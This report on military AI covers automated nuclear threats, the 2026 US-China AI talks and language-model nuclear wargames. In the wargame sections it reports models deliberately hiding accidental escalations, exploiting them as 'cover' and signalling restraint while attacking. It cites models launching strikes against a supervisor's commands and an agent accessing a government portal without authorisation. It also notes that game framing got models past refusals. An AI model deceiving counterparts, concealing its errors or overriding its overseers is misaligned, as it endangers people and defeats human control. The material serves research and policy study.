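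The second experiment, in February 2024, had about 1,060 participants and used milder wording that no longer stressed that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin. Automation still made the threat more believable. It also appeared to make people less willing to cross the line, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The third experiment, in October 2024, involved 117 members of Parliament, who read all three versions. Their average answers varied much less:

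| MPs' average answer | Vague warning | Explicit threat, Putin decides | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs thought a nuclear strike was about equally likely whether or not the threat was automated. But their support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated than when Putin kept control. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, because nobody can bargain with it. Alternatively, the MPs may have expected voters to forgive them more readily for backing down from such an unusual threat.

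These results show a possible temptation, but not that automated threats would work in practice. The participants risked nothing by their answers, and the scenario left them no doubt that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to convince its enemy of that. The experiments also tested only the country under threat, so they do not show whether a leader would accept the danger of an accidental launch. Explicit threats also had a drawback for Russia, because they increased the British public's support for military spending and reduced its support for nuclear disarmament.

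Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automated launch systems, and they suggest international limits on AI in NC3 as one possible response. If they are right about the temptation, the pledge prohibits something that a reckless leader might one day want. It would also be easier to enforce in this case than in most others, because a government that automated its launch systems to pressure an enemy would have to announce that it had done so. A government that automated its retaliation only as insurance could keep the system secret, since the system would not depend on the enemy knowing about it, and other states might learn of it only after it had malfunctioned.

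## The 2026 US-China talks on military AI

Neither the United States nor China endorsed the last REAIM document or voted for the UN resolution on nuclear command, but in 2026 their leaders discussed AI with each other. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The Washington summit produced a few written sentences on AI. The Shenzhen meeting apparently produced a broader promise about the use of force, but outsiders know of it mainly from a television interview that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave after returning home.

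### Two lists of results from Washington

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake.

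Xinhua published China's official list the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The dialogue and the channel are item seven, after cooperation against drug trafficking and before the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta.

The two passages on AI match almost word for word, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. The White House said the next exchange would be "by November 2026", while China said "in November 2026". *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still uses the term AI.

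Neither passage mentions weapons or armed forces. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Xi telling Trump that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". That phrase fits criminals and hackers better than militaries. Officials could still use the channel to explain a malfunctioning military drone, but neither government has publicly promised to do so.

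After its eight numbered items, the Chinese list includes a promise by the two armed forces to finish, "as soon as possible", a memorandum on preventing crises and communicating during them. Officials had been discussing better military channels before Xi arrived, according to The Star's *China, US may unveil measures to boost military ties* (2026). The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), called the one-page Chinese statement "light on details".

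### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz added that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what kind of notice each side would give.

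A recent case shows why the first question is difficult. In June 2026 an agent built by the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. If a similar agent broke into a Chinese ministry, China would want to know quickly whether anyone in the US government had ordered it. The published wording does not settle whether the US government would have to volunteer what it knew or could wait for China to ask. The US government might not know about the intrusion until the company reported it. The wording also leaves open whether the channel is for civilian software, military systems or both.

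The 1963 hotline agreement did not list the situations that would justify a message either, but the hotline served two national leaders, who could decide for themselves when to write. Officials who run an AI channel will probably need instructions on when to send a message, because a duty officer who is unsure whether an event counts will lose time asking a superior.

The two texts also do not name the office that will answer. A military officer could find out whether a drone was following orders, but only an engineer at a company might be able to explain why a model misbehaved. A diplomat would have to call one or the other before replying. The choice matters especially with China, because Beijing declined a call between defence ministers after the 2023 balloon incident. The channel could fail in the same way if it runs through a ministry that the leadership can order to stay silent.

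The texts also do not give a deadline for replies, a date for the channel to open or practical arrangements like those in the hotline agreement. The American and Chinese governments may have agreed on such details in private, and they would have good reason to keep contact procedures secret. They may instead have left the details to be settled in the dialogue.

### The military talks of early November

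A separate set of talks, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, has made more visible progress. Officers and officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November for its fourth session. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy head of a bureau in the Chinese military's international office, led the Chinese side.

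China's defence ministry gave more space to the general relationship in its account of the meeting than the Pentagon did, as Chinese officers have in the maritime talks. According to the Pentagon's statement, relayed in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), the two sides agreed on the importance of "practical communication measures" and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate. The ministry, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), described an exchange on how to carry out the presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation.

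Neither account mentions AI or the signing of the memorandum that the leaders had wanted as soon as possible. Five weeks is a short time to negotiate a memorandum, so its absence does not mean the effort has stalled. But for now the two governments have an AI channel and a military working group, and neither has a stated role in military AI. If a software fault caused an American drone boat to ram a Chinese patrol ship, it is not obvious which of the two would handle the incident.

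### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

Other accounts are less specific. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The article also quotes China's account, which said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had made much the same point in Washington two months earlier, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). "Control" is a stronger word than Bessent's "involved", but the Chinese statement covers AI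 in general and does not mention the use of force or any agreed rule for military operations.

Voice of America (2026) noted, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons was also only a sentence long, but each government published its own version of it. For Shenzhen, the US side has offered a cabinet member's recollection, and the Chinese side a general statement consistent with it.

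It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The Korea Times suggested that the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the two governments kept their promise, since Trump and Xi did talk about AI. If the promise meant a session for specialists, the presidents' conversation was a poor substitute, because specialists could have worked out how the incident channel would operate.

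### Where "major military actions" would draw the line

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the interview. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He seems to have meant all three as the same rule, but they would set different limits. The table gives one reading of what each would require.

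| Act | "Any military decisions" | "Major military actions" | A "major military operation" being "launched" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large air campaign | Human required | Human required | Human required |
| An autonomous weapon choosing a target during that campaign | Human required | Depends on the target and the damage | No requirement, since a person launched the campaign |
| An air-defence battery firing automatically at a missile | Human required | Probably no requirement | No requirement |
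| A drone boat firing on a patrol aircraft in peacetime | Human required | Probably no requirement | No requirement |

The broadest version would prohibit weapons that both countries would want to keep. A Patriot battery in automatic mode, for example, could not work as intended if someone had to approve every interceptor. The narrowest version would require little change, because governments do not let software decide to go to war. The version covering "major military actions" falls between these two and most needs a definition.

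"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the importance of the target or the rank of the officer who would normally give the order. These measures can conflict. An attack that disables one early-warning satellite might kill nobody, but the satellite's owner could take it for the start of a nuclear strike. In a swarm of a thousand small drones, each attack may be minor even if their combined effect is major. Cyber operations are even harder to classify. In the interview, Bessent complained about "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people are using in cyberattacks, but he did not explain whether a military cyberattack would count as a military action under the agreement.

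"Involved" is just as vague. It covers both a general who orders an offensive and then leaves the choice of targets to software, and an officer who approves each target within seconds. If officials are right that a person made every final decision in the Iran war, all the American strikes there, including the one that hit the school at Minab, would satisfy Bessent's rule.

Neither government would have to change its published policies to comply with the agreement. The Pentagon's directive already requires a person to decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon, and in 2018 China objected only to weapons that operate with no human intervention from start to finish. This probably made the agreement easy to reach. It also means that if both governments comply, observers will learn little about whether the agreement had any effect.

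Most of the encounters that have caused trouble between the United States and China fall below the threshold of a major military operation, including the 2001 collision near Hainan and the harassment of the USNS Impeccable in 2009. Similar encounters between unmanned craft could still start a crisis. A rule for those encounters would have to cover small acts, as Colin Kahl's proposed peacetime pledge would.

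Unlike most thresholds, this one depends on how a decision was made rather than on what happened. The side under attack can count the missiles but cannot see whether an officer approved the launch. If it wrongly concluded that a machine had acted alone, it might accuse its rival of breaking the agreement. It might instead hold its fire, hoping that the attack was a malfunction. An attacker that wanted to limit retaliation would then have a reason to blame its software. A working incident channel might help the other side check that claim.

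### Whether a loose understanding is worth having

Some analysts consider the 2026 talks useful despite their limited results. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the Washington summit that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability "more durable and institutionalized" than personal diplomacy between two leaders. Kelly and colleagues, at the Institute for Security and Technology in California, also want regular talks, although they said the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

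Their argument applies more directly to the dialogue and the channel than to the Shenzhen understanding, which came two months later, but a similar argument can be made for the understanding. An American official who opposes a plan to automate a large operation can now say that the president agreed with Xi not to do it, and diplomats can start from a principle that neither leader has disowned. The promise also covers conventional war, where armed forces are much more likely to use AI, while the 2024 promise covered only nuclear weapons. Judging by the Geneva talks, a precise text might have taken years.

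David Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor of the same name who advised Trump on AI) was much less impressed by the September summit. In *The Limits of Trump and Xi's Photo-Op Summit* (2026), he wrote that the visit may have set "a new low for substance" and that the leaders made no headway on regulating AI development. His criticism is fair if the purpose was to slow or regulate that development. But a hotline should be judged by whether it prevents misunderstandings, which it can do without regulating anything.

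The objection to the Shenzhen understanding is more serious, because the understanding is vague and its whole value depends on what the two sides think they promised. If Washington believes that Beijing accepted a rule on military operations and Beijing believes that it endorsed a general principle, the first disputed incident may look like bad faith. The two governments could have written the rule down in Geneva, where on the evening of the Shenzhen meeting their diplomats and those of other governments were arguing over a mandate for the talks on autonomous weapons.

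Together, the September results are worth more than the November one, although the language describing them was less ambitious. Officials can staff a channel, test it and notice when nobody answers. They can't use the Shenzhen understanding in a comparable way until somebody writes it down. A single sentence published by both governments would be enough to establish that they had agreed to the same thing.

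### Chips, trade and politics at home

The talks have so far coincided with a dispute over who may buy advanced computing. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. The most advanced chip China may buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips, an effort he thought was many years behind.

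Bessent insisted that this competition would not affect the military understanding. The new restrictions did not stop the meeting, which gives his claim some support. But he also argued that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and Beijing objects to the export limits that serve this aim. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed technology competition and Taiwan among the difficult questions the September meeting left unresolved.

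Trade could also disrupt the talks. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), the two governments agreed in September to extend their trade truce, due to expire in November, by only two months, leaving disputes over tariffs, rare-earth minerals and technology restrictions for the next round. American officials complained that Chinese deliveries of rare earths were falling short. China had restricted those exports in response to American tariffs the year before, so each government can withhold something the other's technology industry needs. Either could instead show displeasure by cancelling a session on AI, with less harm to itself.

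Disputes over Taiwan are an older threat to the talks. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, urged Trump to make clear that arms sales to the island would depend on its security needs and US law, and would not be used as leverage with Beijing. If Trump follows that advice and approves a large sale, China may suspend talks, as it did in 2022 when it halted the maritime talks over American contacts with Taiwan.

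Both leaders also face suspicion of the subject at home. Many Republicans had expected Trump to pressure Xi in September, according to ABC News' *Trump-Xi takeaways* (2026). Trump had called fears that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" that would help China win the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed warnings from Anthropic's Dario Amodei as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* found that the rhetoric had since cooled, but on the day of the Shenzhen meeting Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*. A rule limited to military operations may be easier for him to defend than one that affects American companies.

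The leaders' next chance to clarify the understanding is the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year. Trade is likely to take up much of their time. Negotiators have left the two presidents to finish the tariff cuts there, on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and to decide whether to extend the trade truce, which runs out in January.

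## Simulated crises played by language models

As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen understanding requires a person to be involved in major military actions, but that person may still take advice from software. Outsiders have never seen what a language model would recommend to a leader in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers have had models play the leaders of imaginary countries and recorded their choices. In the best-known experiment, described in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models reached the level of tactical (battlefield) nuclear use in 95 percent of the games.

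### Wargames before 2026

Governments have long used wargames to study hypothetical wars. In 1983 an American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that the result shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

In the 2020 RAND wargame run by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, people played the governments and commanded heavily automated forces. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the speed of those systems then led to unintended escalation. Because people made the leaders' decisions, the game could not show what a machine would choose in their place.

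In a 2024 study described by Fujimoto and Benz, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play national decision-makers in a simulation that generated the consequences of their actions. The options ranged from trade agreements to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, though peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and found that they could launch nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's commands, and that better reasoning did not remove the risk.

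Evidence that models escalate is more informative when people have faced the same crisis. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in a fictional confrontation between the United States and China without nuclear options. Teams drawn from 214 national security experts, and models simulating such teams, first recommended rules of engagement and later a response to the crisis. The models agreed with the experts on many broad choices but could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' answers. Those answers differed little when the researchers told the models to represent pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so the models were poor substitutes for particular people.

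### How Payne's tournament worked

Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, invented two nuclear powers, Alpha and Beta, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union as they were around 1960. Alpha has better technology and more warheads, while Beta has much larger conventional forces and an unpredictable leader. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

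On each turn, a model chose from 30 options adapted from Kahn's ladder. They ran from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave every option a numerical value for scoring but showed the models only names and descriptions, so they had to infer from the wording which options were more severe.

Each model first assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could announce restraint while attacking. Both sides chose their moves at the same time. The program compared the two actions and gave territory to the side that had escalated further, awarding more when the difference was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright.

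Payne also built accidents into the games. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. The model that made the choice learned that the escalation was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline would win.

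### Nuclear use in almost every game

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack, aimed at the enemy's cities, in 76 percent. No model chose any of the eight options for concessions, withdrawal or surrender.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
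| Wins against other models, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games reaching tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games reaching a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games reaching strategic nuclear war | 0% | 14% (accidents only) | 7% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's results most, raising its win rate from 0 to 75 percent, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 percent. These rates come from few games. If GPT-5.2 had lost two of the deadline games it won, its record in them would have been even.

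The headline figures also depend on how Payne sorted the options. "Tactical use" covers every choice above a certain value on the ladder, including two that are only threats to attack cities. A game could therefore count as having nuclear use even if neither side fired a nuclear weapon. Payne mentions three cases in which a player made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the true rate may be somewhat below 95 percent.

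The finding that no model withdrew also needs qualification, because models chose "Return to Start Line" 45 times, in about 7 percent of their decisions. Payne classifies this option as neutral, but it means sending all forces back to where they were before the crisis, which many diplomats would call a withdrawal.

### Three turns of one game

A game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini shows how the rules worked together. In the scenario, each leader was told that the other side wanted to overthrow their government and that defeat would end their nation's independence. The deadline was turn 20.

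On turn 17, GPT-5.2 signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat against the enemy's forces but carried out only a conventional assault. In its reasoning, Gemini treated such gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and its actions as a consistent pattern. Gemini predicted that on turn 19 GPT-5.2 would fear Gemini's nuclear superiority and "commit to an all-out conventional mobilization".

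GPT-5.2 instead chose several tactical nuclear strikes combined with a threat of strategic attack. Its stated reasons were that it was losing on territory, "the only victory metric", and that Gemini would probably expand its own nuclear attacks. It described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule then raised the action by three steps to strategic nuclear war, and the game ended.

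GPT-5.2's reasoning presented the strike as a way to match an attack it predicted. This supports a less cunning explanation than Payne's, which is that GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for restraint to strike when Gemini least expected it. On either explanation, Gemini had inferred from GPT-5.2's earlier behaviour that its threats were empty, and that inference stopped being reliable as the deadline approached.

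### Thresholds, deadlines and accidents

Although Payne had given them no instructions about firebreaks, all three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear war as different in kind, but they took it anyway. "The agents are sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). They were much more reluctant to go from tactical strikes to all-out nuclear war. Claude often threatened to attack cities but never did. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side was told that the other was about to strike and that hesitation meant annihilation. No country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, so an adviser that treats only all-out nuclear war as a serious limit would be dangerous in a crisis.

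Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 more likely to escalate to tactical nuclear use. It reached that level in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The clearest example is a contest over mineral deposits, because national survival was not at stake. GPT-5.2 was behind on the fifteenth and last turn, when it used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. Its reasoning described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat".

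Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines cannot be fully separated from that of the rest of the scenario. Some of the deadline games also involved an expected first strike or the fall of a government, which might have led to escalation anyway. But real crises also have deadlines, such as the expiry of an ultimatum or the arrival of a missile. If a model's choices can change this much near a deadline, tests without deadlines may make the model look safer than it is.

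Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent when an escalation was unintended, but none did. Some tried to take advantage of the confusion. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing.

Opponents took the accidents as evidence of aggression or bad faith. Payne compares this to the well-known human error of explaining other people's acts by their character and overlooking their circumstances. The comparison may be too harsh, because the opponents had little other evidence. In the middle range of the escalation ladder, Claude's actions went beyond its signals 70 percent of the time, so a rival that saw another surprise had good reason to think it was intended. The failure to disclose accidents is more worrying, because an incident channel like the one Washington and Beijing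 announced in September helps only if the side that made the mistake will report it.

### What the rules rewarded

The scoring probably accounts for some of the escalation, because a model that held back while its rival escalated automatically lost territory. This also makes Payne's evidence against deterrence less convincing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear-level actions, but they would usually have lost territory by backing down.

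Under the game's rules, a side that chose strategic nuclear war alone could win, because the game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. In a real war, the victim might still be able to retaliate. The players also had no voters, allies or survivors to answer to.

The scenarios pushed in the same direction. One included a warning that a leader who seemed weak would lose allies. In another, success required "decisive nuclear action". A third referred to the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons, but included the statement that in the face of national annihilation "all options must be considered". Payne does not report testing whether the models took the crisis to be real. Their reasoning refers to turns, the scenario and a victory metric, so they evidently treated it as a contest with a winner.

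But these rules did not force escalation. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Since all the models played under the same rules, the differences between them are probably real. The overall rate of nuclear use is much weaker evidence, because a different scoring system might have changed it considerably.

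### Other tests in 2026

League and Dawson (2026), of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, came closest to repeating the experiment in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. Unlike Payne's models, these players described their moves in their own words and set their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided war again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

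League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals matter more than the model's disposition. But they ran each version only a few times, and they do not know whether the goals or the free-form moves explain why their results differ from Payne's.

Other tests of GPT-5.2 also suggest that the set-up matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.2 and seven other models what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 crises. The five options ranged from no escalation to nuclear use, and every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 and eight other models the last move of a board game against a country without nuclear weapons. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and that there could be no retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear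 strike in all 90 of its English-language runs, including those where it was already far ahead.

Payne's figures differ from those of Jensen and colleagues more than the models' behaviour does, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include at least one use. A chance of about 9 percent per decision would raise that share to 95 percent. Decisions in a game are not independent, since one nuclear strike makes another more likely, but the calculation shows how a choice that is rare at each decision can become likely over a long crisis.

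Touchent's results also show that goals alone do not explain when models launch. Claude Opus 4.6, given the same instruction to win as GPT-5.2, launched in 90 percent of English runs when it was losing badly but never when it was level or ahead. Language also made a difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which launched in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese when it was already winning. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on the human suffering they cause, but could not check this against the models' training data.

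Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also look for the cause in the training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and much less has been written on how to end a nuclear war or tolerate defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Payne puts more weight on a later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers. That stage may have taught GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that gives way when defeat is certain.

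These explanations are compatible, and nobody has yet measured how much each contributes. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. This small experiment would test their own explanation, though the result might not hold for other models. Models released since these studies may also behave differently.

### What the games say about people

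Panda and Reddie object to treating games between models as wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgment, and part of its value comes from asking the players afterwards why they acted as they did. Games between models provide information about models, and people still control nuclear weapons. League and Dawson accept most of this but expect people and AI to make future decisions together, which would make the AI's part worth studying too.

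Few studies compare models with people, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players face the same choices. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with human results in simulations of four real crises. The models' choices resembled people's in the first rounds but diverged later, so a short trial could overstate how closely a model would match people in a long crisis. The models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation, with little of the adversarial reasoning that Payne found.

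More runs of the same model would not remove its bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak repeatedly while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. To find the bias, researchers have to check the model against something else, such as human players or historical crises. Historical crises are an imperfect check because a model may repeat what it has read. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

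### From players to advisers

There is no public evidence that any military has given a language model authority to launch nuclear weapons. The advice these models give is a more immediate concern, since American forces already used one in the targeting system for the Iran war. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, flooding leaders with information and speeding up escalation.

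Inconsistent advice would add to these problems. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would see one recommendation with a reason, and no sign that the next answer might be the opposite. Asking several times would expose the inconsistency, but consistent models are not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

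The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues point out that the difference may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. It could still mislead an analyst who treated a model's prediction of North Korea's actions as independent evidence of its intentions.

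Safety training may offer less protection than it seems to. Touchent found that several of nine models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all nine took part once the question became a move in an academic game. Military staff often write exercises and hypothetical plans, so they could easily get past such a refusal without meaning to.

Playing against a model may also shape what officials expect of a real enemy. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame with defence attachés from NATO countries, part of an effort to find out whether AI could play a realistic enemy. If the AI escalates more readily than the government it represents, players may learn to expect attacks that the government would not order. The influence of Proud Prophet suggests that such expectations could affect policy.

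*AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that wargames using language models should not inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without a safety case, meaning a documented argument for their safety that others can audit. The danger is greatest when a model both plays a side and decides what happens as a result, because its wording then shapes both the attack and the simulated world's reaction. For now, Matlin would use these games only to look for faults in models that may influence decisions.

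Payne's study shows specific behaviour that a defence ministry could test for before buying a model. For example, the ministry could run the same simulated crisis with and without a deadline, or add an accident to the simulation and check whether the model advises telling the other side about it. The study cannot be used to estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

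## How escalation thresholds for military AI could be written

A defence ministry can test its own AI but not a rival's, so in a crisis it can only watch what the rival's systems do and judge whether they have crossed a line. Apart from human control of nuclear launch, the major powers have agreed on very few such lines for military AI. American and Chinese experts have proposed several, and the wording of each largely determines whether anyone could tell when a state had crossed it.

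### Proposals from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which American and Chinese experts talk without representing their governments. Colin Kahl's list of measures and Xiao Qian's argument about the security dilemma come from an exchange that four participants published in November 2025. Melanie Sisson of Brookings opens the exchange with a model of an AI-powered military crisis.

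Sisson divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases. In the initiation phase, a system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way, perhaps without realising it. The action phase is what the system then does, and the effect phase is the resulting harm to people, infrastructure, military forces or the environment. In the response phase, the injured state may limit the damage at home, fight the forces it holds responsible, or retaliate. If it uses AI in its response, another failure could start the sequence again.

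This model is useful for writing thresholds because a rival can usually see the action and the effect but not how the crisis began. Sisson lists seven possible causes. Three are technical: an error engineers can identify, one they cannot, and natural interference with a signal. The other four are government uses of AI that disrupt or destroy another system's function, whether deliberately, by accident or without authorisation. The crew of a damaged ship might not be able to tell which of the seven was responsible.

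Governments cannot write rules for every crisis at once, so Sisson suggests three ways to rank them. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, although nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. They could count the foreseeable situations in which each type of system might cause a crisis, or they could begin with the systems closest to military use. These methods can produce different priorities. Armed drones that shadow ships would rank high on the last two, because militaries already fly them and often encounter each other. An AI-assisted cyberattack on nuclear command might rank lower on both, but its possible consequences are much worse. Sun Chenghao, one of the Chinese participants, would begin with mature systems and keep watching for immature ones that suddenly become usable.

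Kahl proposes adding a promise to the 2024 US-China Lima understanding that neither country will use AI against the other's NC3, the systems that warn of a nuclear attack and carry launch orders. The existing promise to keep humans in control of launch decisions does not cover such interference.

Sun goes further and calls for "red lines", categories of military AI that the major powers would agree never to use and would treat as taboo. Sun does not list these categories, but says that a person must remain in or on the loop in nuclear command and in identifying targets for lethal attacks. Surveillance and logistics, in Sun's view, could gradually do without constant human control.

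Xiao also recommends "red lines" but uses the phrase for subjects too sensitive for the two countries to cooperate on. Xiao recommends that each country define these subjects and then stop adding to them. Two members of the same delegation therefore used the phrase differently, one for a ban on certain military systems and the other for a limit on diplomacy. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, the two teams in the dialogue saw a need for parallel glossaries so that each would know exactly what the other meant.

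### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

A more detailed proposal builds on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" that would set rules for autonomous aircraft and vessels operating near a rival's forces, especially in peacetime. They argued that such rules are practical because other countries can watch how a drone behaves even though they cannot inspect its code.

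Horowitz and Scharre also drew on prize law, the old European rules for warships and privateers (private ships that governments licensed to attack enemy trade). These ships operated with little supervision at sea, as autonomous vessels may now. The rules specified which ships they could attack, what markings they had to carry and how they should protect captured crews. But in the First World War, submarines could not follow prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, which led to unrestricted submarine warfare. Rules for drones could fail in the same way if following them made a drone much easier to destroy.

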